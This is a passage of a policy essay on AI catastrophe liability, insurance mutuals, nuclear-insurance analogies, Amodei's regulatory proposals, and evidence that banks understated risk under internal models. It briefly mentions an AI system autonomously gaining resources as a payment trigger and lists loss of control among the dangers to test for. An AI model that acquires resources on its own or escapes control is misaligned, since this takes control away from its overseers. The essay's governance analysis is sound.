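The disaster that triggers payment is hard to define. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. A threshold for losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes about whose model caused the harm, but it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness. Reti and Weil suggest that the money could go into escrow after a measurable event and stay there until a court confirmed liability.

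An AI disaster would probably also make technology shares fall, so investors could lose on the bond and the rest of their portfolio at once. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, this might mean the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer. AI developers would pay premiums into a common fund, cover each other's losses and share any surplus. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit that mutual with encouraging brick construction and spreading fire-prevention practices. Members of a mutual have a reason to monitor each other, and AI developers would understand each other's work well enough to do so. But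 five developers are a very small pool, and one accident could empty the fund and damage every member's business.

### How American nuclear plants pay for accidents

When commercial nuclear power began, insurers were unwilling to cover it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that the public could claim compensation, and limited plant owners' liability to encourage private investment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025.

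The owner of each nuclear plant site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.

If an accident costs the public more than $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes these payments, called retrospective premiums, as a form of industry self-insurance. Owners can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, so the 95 reactors in the system provide about $15 billion. If that isn't enough, the owners can owe another 5%, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more.

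An accident that did $2 billion of harm to the public would cost the insurers $500 million and the owners about $15.8 million per reactor. An accident that did $95 billion of harm, half the estimated total cost of Fukushima, would use up the $16 billion and leave about five-sixths of the harm unpaid.

The owners only promise to pay most of this money; they don't set it aside in advance. The law also limits how much they can owe in any one year, which in 2018 was $19 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that this limit protects the owners' finances but could delay payments to victims. The promise is fairly reliable because people would still need electricity after an accident, so most owners would still have income. AI developers, however, might all lose customers and investors at once.

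The system's main test was Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. They quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has been costly enough to require retrospective premiums.

The insurers also try to prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly, share their recommendations with the owners and help set each plant's premium. Since Three Mile Island, owners have also had to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged plant. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own.

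Members of the mutual must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the peer-review body that plant owners set up after Three Mile Island. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

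*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, "in no small part thanks to insurers." It is hard to know how much insurers contributed, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island.

Trout has more direct evidence that insurers assessed the risk well. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the estimate in the latest government report was once in 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. This fits the theory that people who will pay for accidents make better estimates, although the only seller of compulsory insurance can also profit from a high estimate.

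Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the losses above $16 billion and plant owners pay nothing for the protection. If each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing $95 billion of harm to the public, the owner's protection from the $79 billion above the limit is worth about $790,000 a year, compared with the $1.1 million it pays for insurance. If the chance is one in 10,000, the protection is worth $7.9 million a year. A subsidy of this size could lead companies to build plants that aren't worth their full cost.

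Defenders of the limit reply that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, and Trout makes the same argument about AI. If the limit is well above what a developer could pay by itself, and the developer must insure up to that limit, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability without insurance.

### Trout's proposals for AI

Trout's 2024 paper adapts the nuclear system to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from, say, a business that used its model. It would also be capped, so insurers would know the most they could owe, and developers would have to buy insurance.

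He thought a cap much above $200 billion would probably do little to increase care and would mainly discourage development. Whether he is right depends on how quickly extra safety spending stops being useful. In the earlier example, where each $1 billion halves the chance of disaster, a developer with $200 billion at stake would reduce that chance to 0.72%, ten times the level it would reach with the full $2 trillion at stake.

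The $200 billion figure is also out of date. Anthropic could now pay about $250 billion, so a $200 billion cap would protect some of its money from victims' claims. By Trout's reasoning, the cap would have to be much higher today.

In his 2025 paper, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm. Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can also make their customers safer by inspecting them, charging more for dangerous behavior, refusing coverage and paying for safety research. Trout calls this the regulatory effect. Insurance reduces harm if the regulatory effect is larger than the moral hazard.

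Insurance is most likely to reduce risk if firms had poor incentives before they bought it. For example, a homeowner has little financial reason to worry about a fire spreading next door, but a company that insures the whole street does. The insurer must also make a serious effort to reduce risk. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and another in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Both findings fit Shavell's model, in which the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is.

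Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability without making them safer. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason. In negligence cases, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with the usual practice in its industry, so a single insurer for all the leading AI developers could reduce its costs by keeping that standard low. Under strict liability, it would have to pay whatever precautions the developer took, so it would have more reason to improve the industry's safeguards.

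Trout thinks a broad insurance mandate would achieve little. If many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of coverage for all sorts of accidents, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would wait for claims before studying the risks closely. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for specific catastrophic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, biological or otherwise, and attacks on infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of coverage.

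He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, allows plant owners to use self-insurance as part of their primary protection, according to the text reproduced by OpenJurist.

Trout's reasoning here differs from Shavell's. A captive insurer leaves the developer's own money at risk, which in Shavell's model can be better than buying insurance from a company that can't observe how careful the developer is. But Trout thinks the main problems are competition and overconfidence, not a lack of assets, and a captive does little to correct either. A $2 billion policy would add less than 1% to the $250 billion that Anthropic could already pay. For a company that rich, the case for compulsory insurance depends almost entirely on whether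 the insurer would judge risk well.

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of coverage, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. (Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.) He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could create a joint underwriting association, which would force insurance companies to provide the coverage together. This leaves open whether insurers could pay for larger losses, even with a state backstop.

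By January 2026, Trout preferred a voluntary mutual, with a mandate as the fallback. He argued that the government could encourage developers to form a mutual by signaling that it wouldn't oppose one, since federal law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules. In September, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, argued for a mutual that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. But a voluntary mutual has a weakness that Trout had identified in 2025, when he argued that a mandate would probably be necessary because overconfident companies buy too little insurance.

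Kvist, Dattani and Trout have a commercial interest in these proposals. They are, respectively, chief executive, co-founder and research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need to cover AI. Trout says he finished the research for his 2025 paper before joining, and that the company didn't fund it. The paper also argues against a broad mandate, which would probably have brought such a company more customers.

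### What an insurer would pay to prevent

An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, just as a judgment-proof firm's losses stop at its assets. Take the $1 billion safety measure that cuts the chance of a $2 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Its value to the insurer depends on how much coverage the insurer has sold:

| Coverage | Insurer's expected loss without the measure | Value of the measure to the insurer |
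|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

With $2 billion of coverage, the insurer could afford to cut the premium by only $10 million in return for a measure that costs the developer $1 billion. A discount would cover the full cost only if the insurer had about $200 billion at risk. Premiums could still encourage cheaper precautions and would make developers pay a little more for taking on more risk.

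The insurer could also refuse coverage unless the developer adopted the measure. This threat would be powerful if insurance were compulsory and only one insurer sold it. A joint underwriting association could make the demand just to save $10 million, because the developer would pay the $1 billion. Unless a regulator restrained it, the association might even demand precautions that cost more than they were worth to society.

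A mutual's members would pay for any precautions they imposed on themselves. Trout expects a mutual to invest more in prevention than a joint underwriting association, because its members would share the savings. This seems likely for cheap safeguards, and for accidents that the fund could mostly pay for. Members might also support some expensive rules to protect their own companies and the industry's reputation. They would have much less reason to vote for a long delay that cost each of them billions of dollars and mainly protected people outside the industry.

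## The view that financial stakes cannot replace outside regulation

A regulator can order a precaution that neither a developer nor its insurer would find worth the money. Several legal scholars argue that regulators should issue such orders for the largest AI risks, however much the developer stands to lose. Anthropic's chief executive has argued this too since June 2026.

### Shavell's four factors

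*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of making a dangerous activity safer. Under liability, the firm chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm afterward. Under regulation, a public authority sets the precautions in advance. In Shavell's analysis, the choice depends on whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

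Liability works well for car crashes because a carmaker knows its own software, can afford to pay for a crash, and will probably face a claim from the victim. In 2024 BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both went back to systems that need an attentive driver, citing costs. In *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker if the driver was allowed to look away. He concludes that liability makes companies safer much more effectively than regulation.

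The four factors give a less clear answer for frontier AI. A developer knows far more about its own model than any official does, which favors liability. But this advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because no developer has seen an AI-assisted pandemic, whereas carmakers learn from thousands of crashes. Governments may also know things that developers don't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain a pathogen.

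Developers can pay for moderate harms, which favors liability, but not for the largest, which favors regulation. Anthropic could pay for a disaster as costly as Fukushima but not for one as costly as Covid-19. The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favors regulation, especially when criminals misuse its model. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

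Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must also supervise firms that would never have had one. This cost advantage matters less when there are few firms to supervise. An agency with 1,000 staff costing $500,000 each would spend $500 million a year. If the industry's expected harm were $20 billion a year, reducing it by 2.5% would offset the agency's budget.

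Regulation could cost developers more than it costs the agency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He warns that if a company follows a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of its compliance work.

The factors conflict most over the largest harms. Liability would do little about these, but a regulator might understand the danger less well than the developer. In the 1983 working paper that preceded the article, Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

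### What insurers did about cyberattacks

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance. At the time, many people in government and business expected insurers to improve computer security, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and charge lower premiums to customers who used them. They could also change their terms every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

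The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to make computers more secure. One reason was that insurers lacked data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

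Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of testing a company's network. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that asked for closer inspections risked losing customers to competitors that didn't.

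Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent $1 million on better security might save nothing on its insurance. Insurers also worried that one flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Many limited how much coverage they sold and excluded attacks by foreign governments.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. Companies have little reason to publicize their AI failures, and an AI model is at least as hard to inspect as a computer network. Experts disagree about which safeguards work best. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one malfunction could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become frequent enough for insurers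 to model.

Many insurers have so far avoided covering AI-related damage. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on several defenses that every customer must have. He adds that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, so it discourages some risk-taking.

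The early failures also came from a market in which many insurers competed for thousands of customers. A single mutual covering five AI developers wouldn't lose customers to a rival with a shorter questionnaire. The cyber record is therefore stronger evidence against ordinary commercial AI insurance than against the specialized insurer Trout proposes, although a mutual would still lack data on catastrophes.

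Another, more general objection to relying on insurers comes from the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They argued in 2022 that most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. They were criticizing the idea that insurers can act as regulators, which Trout, borrowing their term, calls the "regulation thesis".

Suppose a group of uninsured firms has 10 accidents a year. Insurance alone would make them less careful and raise the number to 14, but the insurers' inspections and deductibles keep it to 12. The insurers can truthfully say they prevented two accidents, but the firms still have two more than they did without insurance. This objection is weaker if the firms were careless to begin with, as Trout believes AI developers are.

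### What Amodei asks of legislators

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier AI models to airplanes and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws such as SB 53. Amodei writes that this was right while the dangers were hard to define, but that the dangers have become clear enough to justify binding rules.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes a detailed proposal that the company published with it. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to test these models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator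 would review each developer's tests and risk reports.

The government could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also impose fines based on a developer's worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeat offenders. A fine of 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. This would address Weil's worry about auditor shopping. But unlike an insurer, an evaluator wouldn't have to pay for a disaster it failed to foresee.

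In September, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this voluntarily. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even supervisors backed by such penalties may not be enough, since federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks before 2008 and those banks still took the risks that led to the crisis.

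Amodei partly answers Karpf in his November essay, because he asks legislators to require embedded evaluators. Stanton (2026) describes the rest of the plan in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could stop training, internal use or public release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the whole industry could advance.

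Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that did not go along could endanger the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the result close to a license to train. He notes that OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day that also called for limits on AI's capabilities but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

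Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The rules' size thresholds would exempt small startups, but a growing rival would find compliance harder to afford than Anthropic would. Congress may not pass the rules soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

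### Regulators know less than developers

Bank supervisors let banks use internal models partly because the banks knew more about their own risks than the supervisors did. AI regulators would start with the same disadvantage. Amodei himself wrote in June that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated decisions. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who favor regulation by insurers, argue in an article for the Cato Institute that government regulators generally know no more than other regulatory bodies and aren't paid for their performance.

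In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that regulators have limited expertise. They recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and add more detailed rules as regulators learn. They assume that officials can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed instructions.

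Such a regulator would be in much the same position as a supervisor approving a bank's internal model. It would have to decide whether to believe the firm's explanation of its methods, but without a backtest to help.

Officials also lack much of what they would need to identify dangerous models, and a power to block those models isn't much use without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a regulatory proposal from OpenAI described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or organize the assessors.

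How much this ignorance matters depends on how common dangerous models are. The model in the earlier example is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% chance of a $2 trillion harm. Releasing it is worth $4 billion, and a perfect test is worth $2 billion to society. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth $1 billion. If the test is right less than 80% of the time, the regulator should ignore it and block the model.

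A developer with $250 billion at stake would release this model whatever the test showed, at an average net cost to society of $6 billion. Even a regulator that knew nothing more could do better by blocking it. But if only one such model in ten were dangerous, releasing all of them would benefit society by an average of $2 billion each. In that case, a regulator that relied on a test would do more harm than good unless the test was right at least 69% of the time.

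In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig suggest a different response to the knowledge gap in banking, arguing that regulators should require much more capital and rely less on complicated estimates of risk. They propose that shareholders provide at least 20–30% of a bank's funding, measured against total assets without risk weights.

In the earlier example, the bank's shareholders gained nothing from the gamble once they had put in 20, the bottom of that range. As with the leverage ratio, a bank couldn't reduce its capital requirement by reporting a lower risk. A rule without risk weights may encourage banks to choose riskier assets, since they require no more capital than safe ones. But with this much capital, the owners would bear most of the resulting losses.

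Only part of this lesson applies to AI. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also a crude measure, and regulators can use it to decide which models to examine without relying on the developer's opinion of the danger. But it doesn't show how much harm a model could do, whereas a bank's total assets put a rough limit on its losses.

According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers limits based on a model's abilities over limits on the computing power used for research, because the first kind rewards developers for making models safer. Such limits could match the level of danger more closely, as risk weights were meant to do. But they would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable in tests.

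### Using regulation and liability together

Amodei's June essay doesn't mention liability law. In November he wrote that regulation should add to existing liability, not replace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He argued that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following the regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He also rejected the view that liability alone could keep AI safe. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed.

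Shavell similarly concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation is inadequate by itself because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk, and liability is inadequate because firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and every $1 billion spent on safety halves that chance. A startup with $10 billion at stake could cause $500 billion of harm. A large developer with $1 trillion at stake could cause $2 trillion. The regulator can't tell how much harm each could do, so it sets the same minimum safety spending for both:

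| Policy | Startup spends | Large developer spends | Total spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | nothing | $2.8 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Minimum of $3.1 billion alone | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Minimum of $1.8 billion plus strict liability | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Best possible spending | $1.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

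If the regulator acts alone, the best spending minimum it can set is $3.1 billion, which is too much for the startup and too little for the large developer. If developers also face liability, the regulator can lower the minimum to suit the startup, because the large developer will spend more than the minimum anyway. But if the large developer had only $250 billion at stake, adding liability would be no improvement over the best minimum alone.

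Many supporters of insurance and regulation accept some version of this combination. Schwarcz and Wolff think liability can help with some AI risks, and that compulsory incident reports would give insurers better data. Trout agrees that insurance won't work well as a form of governance without public policy, including transparency rules and clearer liability. Weil would keep public oversight for risks too large to insure.

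Amodei and Weil still disagree about who should pay for a disaster that happens despite reasonable care. Under Amodei's approach, the developer would owe the victims nothing, while under Weil's it would be strictly liable. Regulation could make this difference more important, because passing every government test would be strong evidence in court that the developer had been careful, even if it gave the developer no formal protection.

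## The evidence that banks understated risk when capital was costly

Government tests, insurance premiums and damages for near misses would all depend partly on what AI developers report about their own models, which would give developers a reason to understate risk. Banks have had the same reason since regulators began basing capital requirements on banks' own risk estimates. Economists can check those estimates far more easily than anyone can check an AI developer's, because some borrowers default every year and trading desks make or lose money every day.

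### The same borrower, with and without a capital charge

Germany has let banks use internal models for credit risk since 2007. In a sample of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose to do so. They were mostly very large and made about half of the loans. They couldn't switch all their loans at once, because a supervisor had to approve the models for each portfolio, and the process could take five years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate of the chance of default and others with a fixed risk weight, but it reported an estimate for both.

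Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this overlap in *The limits of model-based regulation* to test whether banks reported less risk when the estimate affected their capital. Their data covered 2008 to 2012 and came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The banks predicted that 1.8% of loans in the portfolios that had switched would default within a year, and 2.6% did. They predicted 2.6% for the portfolios still waiting to switch, and 2.2% defaulted. A recession alone would not easily explain the underestimate, because these banks overestimated defaults where the estimate did not affect their capital.

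The two groups might have contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan in a portfolio that had switched and the other in a portfolio still waiting to switch. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower for the loan where it determined capital than for the other loan.

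The loans that banks rated safest had the largest errors. The table divides the loans in switched portfolios into four equal groups and shows the capital required for every 100 of unsecured lending:

| Loans, by the bank's own estimate | Actual defaults ÷ predicted defaults | Capital required on the bank's estimate | Capital required on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
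| Second quarter | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. If capital costs 7 percentage points more than deposits, as in the earlier example, not having to hold that extra capital saves the banks about €2.4 billion a year.

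A bank gains most by understating the risk of its safest loans, because required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for those loans under the regulators' formula. Honest, random errors would produce some of the same understatement, since the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk the bank happened to underestimate. But random errors would also make the estimates for the riskiest quarter of loans too high, and those were too low as well.

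The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans in the switched portfolios and 7.9% on the others, and the gap remained among loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its low estimate would have had less reason to charge a high rate. This evidence is weaker than the default figures because the register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, for fewer than 12,000 of almost 300,000 observations. A bank might also charge more because a borrower has few other offers.

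One innocent explanation for understated risk is a winner's curse. Suppose several banks assess a company honestly, and the bank with the most optimistic model offers the largest loan. The bank that lends will tend to be the one that underestimated the risk most, so lenders' estimates will be too low on average even if no bank lowered its estimates to save capital.

The timing fits both this explanation and deliberate understatement. Banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. They did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched, but a bank deliberately understating risk would have had reason to avoid that too, since a supervisor would easily notice sudden cuts to its estimates for thousands of old loans. A bank with a falsely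 optimistic model should also have charged too little interest, and these banks charged more.

The winner's curse also doesn't explain why banks' risk estimates varied with their own capital. When two banks with approved models lent to the same company in the same year, the one with less capital reported a lower chance of default. Among loans from the best-capitalized banks, with capital ratios above 16.7%, the estimates were, if anything, too high.

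### Several banks, one loan

Large American companies often take out syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Regulators collect each bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

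One bank's risk estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point drop in a bank's capital ratio, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weak and strong banks reached about one percentage point. Even a smaller difference affects how much capital a bank must hold. If a bank lowers its estimate from 1.5% to 0.8%, the risk weight falls from about 90% to 75%, and the capital required for a loan of 100 falls from 7.2 to 6.

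A bank might hold little capital because it is optimistic, and report low risk for the same reason. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and found that it reported less risk in quarters when it had less capital. This rules out lasting optimism as the explanation, but a bank might still have become more optimistic, and so reported less risk and let its capital run down.

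Weak banks might also report lower risk because they join only the loans they consider unusually safe. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked only at new loans and the banks that arranged them. Those banks earn fees and have a relationship with the borrower, which gives them reason to lend whatever they think of the risk. The link between capital and reported risk was even stronger in this group.

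Weak banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged than strong banks' estimates did. Weak banks apparently used some information about their borrowers to set interest rates but left it out of the risk estimates they reported.

The comparison shows only how banks differ from each other. If every bank understated a loan's risk by half, no bank would be far from the median. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates they reported did not yet set their capital. Among the American banks alone, the link was statistically clear with only one of the two measures of capital. Plosser and Santos kept the main conclusions in the published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

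### Risk weights after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries before and after supervisors approved their internal models. They had no data on individual loans, so they used each bank's average risk weight, which is its risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. In their 2013 working paper, approval lowered this figure by 2.9 percentage points, from a typical 51.5% to 48.6%. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

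This fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Regulators had set slightly lower capital requirements under the new approach to compensate banks for the cost of building the models. Banks might also have moved into safer assets, measured risk more precisely, or made honest modelling errors. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to distinguish manipulation from these other explanations.

The evidence about safer assets is mixed. The average effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the types of loans a bank held, but few banks published that information, so the sample shrank to 148 observations. Weakly capitalized banks still showed a statistically significant fall in that small sample.

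If honest errors explained the fall, the weak banks should have later made more bad loans. They did not report more bad loans, but a struggling bank may also be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

The evidence from banks that later failed is more troubling. Mariathasan and Merrouche counted a bank as failed if it went bankrupt or if a government rescued it, nationalized it or forced it into a merger. Banks without approved models reported rising risk before they failed, as one would expect. Banks with approved models did not, and the weakly capitalized ones among them reported falling risk. In *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, Mariathasan and Merrouche show that average risk weights predicted bank failures much less accurately after approval.

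### When trading losses exceed the limit

Trading offers a cleaner test because a bank states its value-at-risk limit before the loss occurs. If the bank's model is accurate, losses exceed the limit (an "exception") on 1% of days, or about 0.63 times a quarter, whether the bank takes large risks or small ones. A weak bank that gambles should therefore report a higher limit but exceed it no more often than other banks.

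*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses figures from the financial reports of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, slightly fewer than expected. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. The limits were therefore too high in calm years and too low in the crisis. A bank that reported honestly would show the same pattern if its model relied mostly on recent prices.

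The differences between banks are harder to explain innocently. Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own average. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that such a bank was understating its trading risk by about 20%. The effect was larger for banks with big trading operations, after a bank's share price had dropped, and when the whole financial system was under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with more than four extra exceptions.

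The crisis might have hit the banks with the worst models hardest, costing them equity and producing exceptions at the same time. To address this possibility, Begley and colleagues looked at a threshold in the backtesting rules. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in a year avoids extra scrutiny, so a bank with a good record has a reason to set its limits cautiously. But a bank that has already had four in the past nine months will probably face scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another.

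Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the previous nine months averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. The theory predicts this jump, but the second group contained only 24 observations. A bank with many past exceptions probably also has a worse model, so it will keep having them.

### How a bank can choose a lower number

A bank can lower its reported trading risk without entering a false figure, by choosing the method that gives the answer it prefers. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three such choices at 17 global banks between 2002 and 2019:

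| Choice left to the bank | Option that gives the higher risk estimate | Approximate effect on reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| How to simulate losses | Generate many random scenarios instead of replaying past price moves | 10% higher |
| How to reach a ten-day figure | Scale up a one-day figure instead of calculating ten days directly | 13% higher |
| How much price history to use | More than the required year | 50% higher |

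Outside volatile periods, the choices that lowered reported risk did not lead to frequent exceptions, so a bank could use them for years without being penalized. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to choose the cautious methods, making less use of random scenarios and longer price histories. However, they were more likely to calculate ten-day risk by scaling up a one-day figure, which should have raised their reported risk. Two of the three choices therefore fit the idea that weak banks pick convenient methods, but the third is evidence against it.

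The latest version of this work, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks that chose the softer simulation method, replaying past prices, had higher actual market risk but reported less of it. This counts against the explanation that struggling banks chose the method just to save money, since it is simpler than generating scenarios.

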